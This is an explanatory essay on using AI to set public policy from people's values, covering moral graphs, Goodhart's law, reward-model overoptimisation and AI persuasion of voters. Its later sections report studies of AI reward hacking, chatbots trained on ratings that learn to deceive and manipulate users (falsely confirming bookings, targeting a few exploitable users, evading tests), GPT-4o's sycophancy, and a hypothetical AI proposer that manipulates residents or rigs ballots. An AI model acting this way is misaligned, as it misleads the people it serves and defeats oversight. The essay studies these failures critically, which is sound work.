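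The team recruited 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot, such as how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked what the answer should take into account. If participants gave a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what good thing the rule was meant to protect, or asked about a time when they had lived by it. It turned each participant's answers into a *values card*, a short list of what that person pays attention to when making such a choice. Some participants who began by saying that the girl should follow the Bible ended with cards about helping her consult mentors she trusts.

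The team then combined the cards into a *moral graph*, a map of which values people consider wiser than others in a given situation. GPT-4 wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether each person had become wiser. If most said yes, the team added an arrow between the two values. To find the leading values, the team used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the first judgment also raises D's score, although nobody compared D with B.

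The typical participant took 15 minutes, and the finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The judgements were highly consistent, with only one small cycle of values each judged wiser than the next. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt the process represented them well and 89% thought the graph was fair. But each participant saw their own value with two neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one less wise, and said whether theirs was in a fair position. Participants did not judge the whole graph or a chatbot that followed it.

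The team hoped that relevant experience would count without anyone having to name the experts. They found 60 conversations about the abortion question in which the participant had had an abortion or considered one. As more people took part, the most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is promising, though it concerns only one value in one scenario.

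Participants were also about as likely to approve of cards written for a different question (38.3%) as of cards written for their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are so general that people would approve of them for any question, which would undermine the claim that they give precise guidance.

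The largest weakness is GPT-4's role. It conducted the interviews and wrote the cards, and the team instructed it to write stories in which the change looked like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the results. One check would be to write equally persuasive stories for the opposite change and see whether people still preferred the original direction. The interviews may also alter the values they are meant to record. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that when researchers instructed a chatbot to make 53 people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient, the changes lasted, though the moral graph's chatbot had no such instruction.

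A stronger test would check whether the values on a person's card predict what she later says or does. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) describes such a test for privacy. Participants played a role-playing game, a language model inferred their values from it, and the researchers compared the model's predictions with the answers participants gave to ten yes-or-no questions a few days later.

Even an accurate graph might be little help with public policy. People who disagree about whether abortion should be legal can agree that a chatbot should help a frightened girl think and find support, but a legislature has to settle the question they disagree on. Klingefjord and colleagues left out the few conflicts that their process could not resolve, about 4% of cases, and concede that it offers no solution when one side must lose. They suggest voting, or separate models for separate groups, but a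 city cannot give each resident a separate congestion charge.

### Richer models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, present the moral graph as an early example of *thick models of value*, which record why people care about something and how their values relate to one another. Preferences leave this out, and Edelman and colleagues think that simply writing values down as text is not much better. One public exercise in setting principles for a chatbot produced "The AI should be fun", which gives a developer little guidance on what to build. A slogan such as "Family Values" may express a considered position or only signal which side someone is on.

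They would therefore restrict what counts as a value. A designer might accept only things that people care about for their own sake, or only those that arise from real moral situations. She might also require that a new value improve on an old one, for instance by showing when honesty should give way to tact. The designer would fix the form of values but let people supply the content.

Edelman and colleagues suggest that AI representatives with thick models could negotiate on citizens' behalf when a company's AI system plans a project too fast for ordinary consultation. No experiment has tested this idea, and they describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical". Their main evidence about people is the moral graph trial, which three of them ran.

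### Who chooses the replacement?

If a city stops aiming at its residents' preferences, somebody has to choose another target. Nussbaum wrote the list of capabilities, though she offers it for public debate. Klingefjord and colleagues defined which convictions count as values. They class "Abortion is murder" as ideological, so their chatbot asks further questions until it has something else to put on the card. But a woman who says this may mean it literally and think it the most important thing she has to say, and a vote would count her view as she gave it.

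The best argument for keeping preferences as the target is that the officials and researchers who would correct people's mistakes about what they want also make mistakes, and they don't have to live with the results. A person can also contradict anyone who misstates her preference, but she has no special standing to contradict an expert's theory of what is good for her.

Defenders of preferences do not have to count preferences that rest on mistakes. Harsanyi's *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977) proposes counting a person's "true" preferences, those she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a fit state to choose. James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) similarly counts the desires a person would form if she properly understood what she was choosing. If a patient asks for a medicine that would poison her, a doctor who refuses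 it corrects her by her own standard, because she wants to get well.

This answers the objections that depend on a lack of information. Someone who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds can look at all three figures and revise her answer. A resident who opposes a congestion charge because she thinks traffic will not fall can see the results of a trial. Harsanyi also separated what a person wants for herself from what she would favour impartially, which partly answers Sen's point about commitment.

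The reply is much weaker against adaptive preferences. Suppose Jayamma really had come to accept lower pay. She already knew what the men earned, so telling her would change nothing. To get a different answer, a theorist has to imagine her with other expectations, perhaps after a different upbringing, and then explain why that imaginary woman's preferences should count. This is why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as only a partial solution. When a person's values change, neither the earlier nor the later values are necessarily better informed.

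Edelman and colleagues object to the whole approach on the same grounds. They ask "What counts as 'full information'?" and argue that any answer relies on judgements from outside the person's preferences. Harsanyi openly made such a judgement when he excluded sadism, envy and malice. He was making a moral decision rather than correcting a mistake.

Critics who would replace preferences with the norms people would agree to, or the values they would find wiser, also rely on imagined conditions that somebody has to specify. Idealisation therefore gives neither critics nor defenders of preferences an advantage, and it matters more whether the person can reject the result. A council can give a resident the traffic figures and ask her again what she wants. If an AI system instead predicts what she would want after years of reflection that she will never do, no answer she gives can show that the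 prediction is wrong.

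## Whether a measured preference survives optimisation

Whichever of these views a city adopts, it has to give an AI system something to measure, such as votes, incomes or people's ratings of a draft. When the system searches for the policies with the highest scores, it tends to find ones that score better than they should.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was writing about British monetary policy, but people now apply the term *Goodhart's law* to any *proxy failure*. In a proxy failure, a proxy keeps rising under optimisation while the thing it stood for levels off or falls.

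### Four ways a measure can fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that often occur together. In the *regressional* kind, selecting for a high score also selects for luck. Suppose a ministry tries 50 ways of teaching reading and adopts the one whose pupils scored highest on a test. The method is probably good, but its pupils probably also had a good day, so next year's results will tend to be worse. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that this is unavoidable while the measure is inexact.

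In the *extremal* kind, the search goes beyond the range in which the measure worked. Suppose a city has tried tolls of one, two and three euros, and each extra euro made residents happier with the traffic. A model that fits a straight line to these results might recommend a toll of 30 euros, which would drive away the shops' customers. The relationship may have been curved all along, with too little data to show it, or it may change beyond some point.

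*Causal* failure can happen when a designer acts on the measure without acting on what it was meant to indicate. Bus routes with few complaints are usually reliable. If the council closes the complaints line, the complaints stop but the buses are as late as before. The council may have understood how complaints relate to reliability, but closing the line broke that relationship.

In the *adversarial* kind, someone else responds to the measure to serve their own aims. The standard example, possibly a legend, comes from colonial India, where the authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The simulated workers who shifted their income between tax years did much the same. The AI system could itself be the adversary if it can win votes by changing what voters want.

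### Choosing the best of a thousand proposals

A simple calculation can illustrate the regressional kind. Suppose an AI system writes a batch of policy proposals. Each has a true value to residents, but the system has only a score, which is the true value plus an error. True values and errors are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The city adopts the proposal with the highest score.

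With 10 proposals, the winner's score is about 2.2 on average and its true value is about 1.1. The two differ because a proposal can score highly by being good or by being lucky, and here both contribute equally. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When both means are 0, a proposal with score $s$ has an expected true value of

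$$s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

With 1,000 proposals, the winner scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3. The overstatement has roughly doubled, so the city will be more disappointed with the result. It was still right to keep searching, because the benefit to residents has also roughly doubled.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest kind of failure to fix, because a designer can correct for it with ordinary statistics. The correction halves every score if all are equally reliable, so the same proposal wins, but the winner can change if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one proposal scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and another scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected true values are 1.5 and 2, so the city should adopt the second proposal despite its lower score.

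The favourable result depends on the scoring errors being normally distributed. Suppose instead that the scoring model mistakenly adds between 100 and 1,000 points to one proposal in 1,000, picked at random. Any such proposal will score higher than all the ordinary ones, but its true value will on average be 0, the same as that of a proposal chosen at random.

| Number of proposals | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's true value, with rare huge errors |
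|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

A small search is unlikely to include a policy whose score is far higher than it deserves, so it works almost as well as before. A search of 10,000 policies almost certainly includes one, and the city ends up choosing it for its very high score even though it is no better than a random policy.

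A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors are independent of true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail than they do, the expected true value of the selected proposals eventually returns to the average as the score required for selection rises. If the errors have a thin enough tail and true values have no upper limit, expected true value keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also show that the tail of the error is critical. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimisation is useless and *strong* when it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that when true values have the heavier tail, because a few policies are far better than the rest, searching for high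 scores remains worthwhile.

A predicted vote share cannot exceed 100%, so a vote model's error cannot exceed 100 points. But the best policies may differ by only a few points of real support, so predicting 90% for a policy with 40% support could do as much damage as a much larger error. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of true values in practice. For instance, a model trained on data from few rural voters might overrate the policies that hurt them.

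### Measured over-optimisation

The best measurements of this effect come from language models. Developers often train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then tune a chatbot to score well on it. The reward model serves the same purpose as the simulated voters in Democratic AI.

Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far developers could optimise against a reward model before the answers got worse. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they replaced people with a large reward model, whose scores they called the "gold" reward. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained much smaller proxy reward models on the results. As they optimised against a proxy, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

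The team measured the amount of optimisation by a distance $d$, the square root of the *KL divergence*, which is a standard measure of how far the system's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. When the system writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold reward follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and under reinforcement learning it follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

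Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains, $\beta$ describes how quickly they erode, and both depend on the proxy. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the first curve would peak at a distance of 2, equivalent to choosing among about 150 answers, and return to its starting level at a distance of 4, or about 24 million answers. The team chose the first formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

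As the worked example shows, normal errors cannot produce a peak, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are better in the training data, a proxy may learn that length is always good, and the search will then find answers that are too long to be useful. Larger proxies and more data raised the peak, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

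The gold reward came from a model, so this experiment does not measure the further gap between what people approve of and what they want. It also used models from the GPT-3 family, which are now very old. Later work has found the same pattern in newer systems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the second formula to results from training methods that use no separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality.

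Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. They wanted to know how much the amount of preference data matters. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they find that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

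So either data or optimisation limits the achievable gain, and adding more of the other does not help. More data also brings steeply diminishing returns. The team's proxy datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and by this formula that 500-fold increase raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues liken the process to picking from a series of normally distributed values using noisy comparisons, which is close to the city choosing among its proposals. They have not yet tested the formula on human preferences.

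In other recent experiments, the true reward never rose. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy that rewards surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Stopping earlier would not have helped, so the problem was the measure more than excessive optimisation.

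A measure can also look good because its designers tuned it on the cases they checked. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers adjusted an AI judge until it agreed with people on 80% of a small set of cases, but it agreed with them on only 51.9% of the full set. In the same project, a change that matched the judge's phrasing but added nothing of substance raised one pass rate from 23.1% to 80%.

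According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before scoring do better in validation tests than those that score immediately, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses once developers optimise a system for the models' scores. A city that compared vote models only on past referendums could therefore choose one that does worse when used to optimise proposals.

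These studies do not establish a single failure rate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that exploiting a learned reward is a different mechanism from cheating on a visible test or tampering with the computer that runs it. One benchmark of tool use found exploits in 0.6% of cases for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a related model tuned by reinforcement learning. This suggests that optimisation can make a system more likely to exploit a test, but it is a single comparison within one model family and does not show how far a vote model can be trusted.

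### Virtual votes and human votes

Democratic AI offers a more direct test because its designers published the votes of both virtual players and real people. If the search had exploited mistakes in the virtual players, HCRM should have won a smaller share of the vote among people. Each cell below gives HCRM's vote share among virtual players, then among people.

| Coins per tail player | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
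|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.5% → 56.8% | 60.6% → 62.2% | 51.3% → 43.5% |
| 4 | 61.7% → 70.3% | 54.6% → 66.7% | 51.0% → 51.8% |
| 6 | 64.4% → 62.8% | 53.0% → 58.3% | 51.6% → 58.2% |
| 8 | 64.2% → 68.8% | 52.3% → 57.5% | 51.5% → 51.1% |
| 10 | 67.5% → 70.7% | 52.1% → 59.8% | 51.9% → 64.5% |

The worst result fits the suspicion. Under the greatest inequality, HCRM's vote share against the liberal egalitarian rule was nearly eight percentage points lower among people than among virtual players. The network had trained against this same rule, so its vote share among virtual players was the score it had learned to maximise.

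But people liked HCRM better than the virtual players did in 11 of the 15 comparisons, and by an average of 3.7 points across all 15. Against the libertarian rule under equality, its share rose from 52.1% with virtual players to 59.8% with people, an equally large gap in the other direction. Selection for lucky errors would make the predictions too high, but they missed in both directions and were more often too low.

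Chance accounts for some of the differences. When everyone has 10 coins, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical, and the virtual players gave HCRM almost the same share of the vote against each. People gave it 59.8% in one test and 64.5% in the other, a difference of almost five points between two tests of the same contest. The eight-point drop under the greatest inequality is between 1.5 and 3 standard errors, depending on how strongly votes within a group were correlated. It is also the largest drop of 15, so chance probably exaggerated it.

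If the drop is real, its cause is uncertain. The virtual players imitated both how people contribute and how they vote, and either imitation could be wrong. Koster and colleagues point out that people and virtual players contribute similarly, which makes the voting formula the more likely source of the error. A shortage of data does not obviously explain the drop. The pilot studies included 322 games with these endowments and none in the standard setting where tail players have 8 coins. Yet in that standard setting, the prediction against liberal egalitarian was off by less than half a point.

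The table therefore shows little sign of over-optimisation but cannot rule it out. The network may have gained some votes by exploiting the virtual players while other errors hid the effect. To see a curve like Gao and colleagues', the team would have had to stop training at several points and put each version to a human vote. The design may also have limited over-optimisation, because a rule without memory that treats all four seats alike has few ways to exploit a quirk in its voters.

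The team safeguarded the published result by testing the finished rule on new people. They used exclusion lists to stop anyone from joining twice, but could not be certain of catching everyone. On virtual votes alone, HCRM would have won all 15 contests, including the one it lost with real voters.

### When voters have a reason to misreport

So far the errors have come from the model. Voters can also introduce errors by voting for something other than what they want. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved what is now called the *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*. It applies to any rule that picks one winner from any set of ranked ballots without using chance, when at least three options can win. Every such rule either lets one voter's ballot alone decide the winner or sometimes gives a voter a reason to misreport her ranking.

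Suppose nine residents choose between no congestion charge, a charge of two euros and a charge of four. Each votes for one option, and a tie means no charge. Four residents want no charge and four want two euros. The ninth wants four euros but would settle for two. If she votes honestly, the result is a tie and she gets no charge. If she votes for two euros, it wins by five votes to four. She does better by misreporting her preference, and a system trained on the ballots would learn that nobody wants a charge of four euros.

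Changing the voting rule can make such opportunities rarer or harder to spot, but the theorem means that no rule of this kind removes them without creating a dictator. The theorem also applies to the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses to choose a statement.

The Democratic AI vote gave players no reason to misreport which referee they preferred. They had only two to choose from, and a lottery weighted by vote share decided which one ran the last rounds. Whatever the other three players did, voting for referee A instead of B made A 25 percentage points more likely to be chosen.

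The lottery would also work with three referees, because a player would still do best by giving her 25 points to her favourite. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it uses chance. The drawback is that unpopular options sometimes win. If a city chose its tax system this way, a proposal with 5% of the vote would have a 5% chance of becoming law, and few people would accept that from a government.

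The players also had nothing to gain by misleading a system that would design rules for later groups, because they were supposed to take part only once. A city's residents might gain by misleading it, because they would have to live under the rules it based on their votes.

### Remedies and their costs

The most reliable remedy is to ask new people about the finished policy. In the worked example, the winner of 1,000 proposals scores 4.6, but a second measurement with an independent error would average 2.3, its true value. If the city remeasures the top ten proposals and announces the highest new score, it is selecting for luck again and needs another test. New tests also cost money, and testing a public policy may mean that people live under a bad rule until researchers discover the problem.

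Designers can instead collect new judgements during the search and retrain the model on them, as HCMD-zero did. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a search of length $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

to the final gold reward. Going from one round to four would help as much as going from four to sixteen, so every further improvement takes many more rounds of human data. The estimate assumes that each new model is as good as the last, and Gao and colleagues had not tested it. Retraining also leaves the regressional part of the problem untouched.

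The designer can also search less by stopping early, considering fewer proposals or penalising the system for moving far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty had about the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the best achievable answers. The designer has to know roughly where the peak is to stop at the right moment, and Aouad and colleagues' formula offers some guidance. With ten times as many comparisons, a designer can reasonably choose among up to ten times as many candidates, though she should expect only a slightly better winner.

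Limits on how far training can move a system from its starting point can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. If extremely high scores are common enough in the system's ordinary output, training can raise the average score enormously by making them slightly more frequent, which hardly changes the system. Kwa and colleagues prove that in such cases the measured reward can grow without limit while the true value stays no higher than at the start. They suggest capping the reward or using one with thin tails. The two reward models they examined seemed to have thin tails, but both were small, and Kwa and colleagues expect that future models may not have them.

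For a city, staying close to the starting point means staying close to existing policy. Social Environment Design limits its planner in this way. This rules out some disasters, but it would also rule out a congestion charge in a city that had never had one.

Designers can also allow for uncertainty about the objective when searching for a policy, for example by training several vote models and distrusting a policy on which they disagree. Suppose three models predict support of 58, 60 and 62% for one toll, and 41, 85 and 90% for another. The second toll has the higher average, 72%, but a pessimistic designer who goes by the lowest prediction would choose the first. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which pessimism or combining models reduced the harm from over-optimisation.

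Comparing several models works only if they make different mistakes. Models trained on the same survey tend to share its errors, and their agreement then gives false confidence. A dozen models predicting votes from Stockholm's 2005 survey would probably all have missed the later rise in support for the congestion charge, and none would have looked uncertain. A new survey could reveal that error only after the city had run the charge for long enough to change people's minds.

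## Whether a proposer can win by changing or steering the voters

Asking new people about a finished policy exposes the mistakes in a vote model only if the proposer has not influenced those people. Suppose an AI system designs a congestion charge, and its training rewards it for the votes the charge receives. It might win votes by finding a better charge, but it might also win them without changing the charge. It could change what residents want by making them ashamed of driving, misinform them by promising a larger fall in traffic than it predicts, or control which options they compare by putting the charge on the ballot beside something much worse.

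Politicians and campaigners have always tried to change or steer voters, and people also change their minds for good reasons. An AI system adds the possibility of *preference influence* that nobody intended, where the system raises its score by changing what people want or say because this is easier than serving what they already want.

The Democratic AI system had little opportunity to change or steer the voters. Its rule, HCRM, divided coins and could not speak to the players. It had no memory, so it could treat players well just before the vote only by inferring the round from their contributions. The researchers chose its rivals and varied which rule came first. However, every group began with practice rounds of equal division, which might have made any other rule look good. Koster and colleagues ran extra tests in which players also tried the libertarian rule beforehand, and report that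 people still preferred the AI's rule in every case they checked.

A language model that drafts a by-law, explains it and answers residents' questions has far more opportunity to influence them. It chooses which facts to mention, how to describe the alternatives and often what the alternatives are.

### When the policy changes what people want

Even an honest system runs into difficulty if its policies change people's preferences, because "give people what they want" then has several meanings. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem formally. Reinforcement learning normally scores everything a system does with one fixed reward function. In their model, the reward function $R_\theta$ depends on a person's state of mind $\theta$, which the system can alter. The designer then has to decide which state of mind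 counts. If $a_t$ is what the system does in period $t$, three of the possible objectives are, in simplified form,

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(a_t) \qquad\quad \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(a_t) \qquad\quad \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(a_t)$$

From left to right, they judge every period by the person's initial preferences, by her preferences at the time, and by her final preferences.

Suppose a city is deciding whether to close a shopping street to cars for the next two years. Mia likes driving down it. By her present preferences, a year with cars is worth 3 to her and a year without them is worth 1. If the city closes the street for the first year, she will come to prefer it that way. From then on, a year without cars will be worth 8 to her and a year with them 0.

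| Plan | Initial preferences | Preferences at the time | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cars for both years | 3 + 3 = **6** | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Close the street for both years | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 8 = **9** | 8 + 8 = **16** |

A system that goes by Mia's initial preferences keeps the street open to cars. With either of the other objectives, it closes the street, but only because this will change her mind.

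The numbers would be the same whether she changed her mind because she found that she enjoys sitting outside a café or because the city misled her with a year of advertising. Most people would accept the first kind of influence and object to the second. Carroll and colleagues likewise say of their own examples that a designer often cannot tell from the mathematics alone whether a change is legitimate.

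Going by people's initial preferences would have ruled out Stockholm's congestion charge, which most people opposed until they had lived with it. It can also hold people to views they would otherwise have outgrown, and it does not always prevent harmful influence. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial preferences would push him to become a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he was.

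Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective requires a plan to be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Closing the street fails this test because, by Mia's initial preferences, it scores 2 and keeping the cars scores 6. A city that followed this rule could rarely change anything people were used to.

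Making a system plan less far ahead helps in some cases. If it considered only the first year, it would leave Mia's street open. But planning less far ahead also encourages influence that brings immediate gains, such as clickbait, which does its harm only later, when people stop trusting the source. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers cannot avoid deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable.

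### Training on people's approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models learn to influence people when doing so earns better ratings. The researchers trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models, which played the users. The settings included personal advice, travel bookings and political questions.

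The chatbots started with ordinary safety training, but within a few rounds they had learned to win approval in harmful ways. They encouraged bad decisions, left out drawbacks, and reported that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. On political questions, they learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

In one version, only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for harmful answers. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background information and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often detected no problem in the trained models. If a city trained a system on residents' ratings, an average across all residents could likewise hide how the system treated a few of them.

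The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were only partly successful. Mixing safety examples into the training made little difference. Removing harmful conversations from the training data with another model helped in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from travelling instead.

No real users took part, and the researchers deliberately simulated users whose ratings a chatbot could exploit. The models were also small and are now old. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does. Williams and colleagues cite a separate study in which training led language models to mislead the real people rating them.

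A milder version of the problem has occurred in ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. A small group of users had tried the new version before its release and seemed to like it, so they would presumably have voted to approve it.

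As a precaution, a city can let residents rate a proposal without using those ratings to train the chatbot that explains it to them. This avoids rewarding the chatbot for winning residents' approval, although it may still have learned to flatter people during its original training.

### How far a conversation can move opinion

Several large experiments have measured how much a chatbot can change political views when somebody instructs it to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their answers with those of a control group who had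 no such conversation.

The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, raised agreement by almost 12 points. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. In a follow-up with some participants a month later, 36 to 42% of the original effect remained.

In these experiments, giving the model personal information about voters added less than one point to its persuasiveness, although many people worry that AI systems will tailor arguments to each voter. Instructing the model to use plenty of facts and evidence worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Models that made more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive.

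The team also trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the persuasiveness of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a much larger commercial model. A campaign with little money could therefore use this method.

Persuasion came with some loss of accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the team told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, not the source of the persuasion, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

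Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Nature, 2025). On a 100-point scale, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved people who leaned towards Donald Trump 3.9 points in her direction, and one supporting Trump moved Harris supporters 1.5 points in his. The shifts in Canada and Poland were about 10 points. These effects were larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

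In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. A commentary on the study, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), warns that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". A city could therefore tell a chatbot to be truthful about both sides of a referendum and still misinform voters more about one side than the other.

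*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters could win up to £1,000, chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Some later returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The table gives each group's effect on agreement, compared with a non-political chat.

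| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed the position they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a non-political chat, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

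The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it delivered. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

People were poor at noticing which claims were false. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with the feeling of having learned a lot. A city that wanted its chatbot to inform residents without overwhelming them could limit the length and speed of its answers, though people felt they had learned less from the restricted AI.

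### Attention, and what happens after the experiment

These effects depend on people being willing to talk. In the 2026 experiments, participants were paid for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would spend that long discussing a by-law with a campaign's chatbot. If one in fifty did, a 13-point shift among them would move average opinion by only about a quarter of a point. Both teams led by Hackenburg treat attention as a major limit on AI persuasion. Lin and colleagues' participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia cautions that the results may not carry over to real campaigns.

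Other experiments have found weaker effects or ways to reduce them. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring a message nor letting people discuss it with the AI was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The British experiments, which were much larger, did find an advantage for conversation. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's mistakes about economics and was less persuasive when they believed it was politically biased. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

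The shifts in opinion also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

A temporary change in voters' views can decide a referendum if it lasts until polling day. The law then stays in force after voters have returned to their earlier views. A city could guard against this by holding a second vote after a year, or by surveying people again before the law takes effect.

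The limit on attention may also be weaker for a government's system than for a campaign's. A resident who wants to know whether she will have to pay a new charge has a reason to ask the city's chatbot, and may trust its answer. If the same system drafted the proposal for the charge and gains from its approval, it has a conflict of interest that she cannot see. The city could have a separate system answer her questions and invite opponents of the charge to check the answers.

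### Choosing what voters compare

A proposer can also win by choosing which alternative voters compare the proposal with, without changing anyone's mind or telling them anything false. HCRM beat the strict egalitarian rule easily but the liberal egalitarian rule only narrowly. A proposer who controlled the ballot could have held only the vote against the strict egalitarian rule and claimed the support of two thirds of the voters.

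What happens if voters reject a proposal also affects what a proposer can get them to accept. Suppose most residents want a toll of two euros and like other tolls less the further they are from two. If the city offers them a single proposal and rejecting it means no toll, they will accept anything below four euros, because 3.90 is closer to two than zero is. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal described this kind of power in 1978. A system rewarded for revenue as well as votes would have an incentive to propose 3.90. Letting residents or opposition parties add a two-euro option to the ballot would remove the proposer's advantage.

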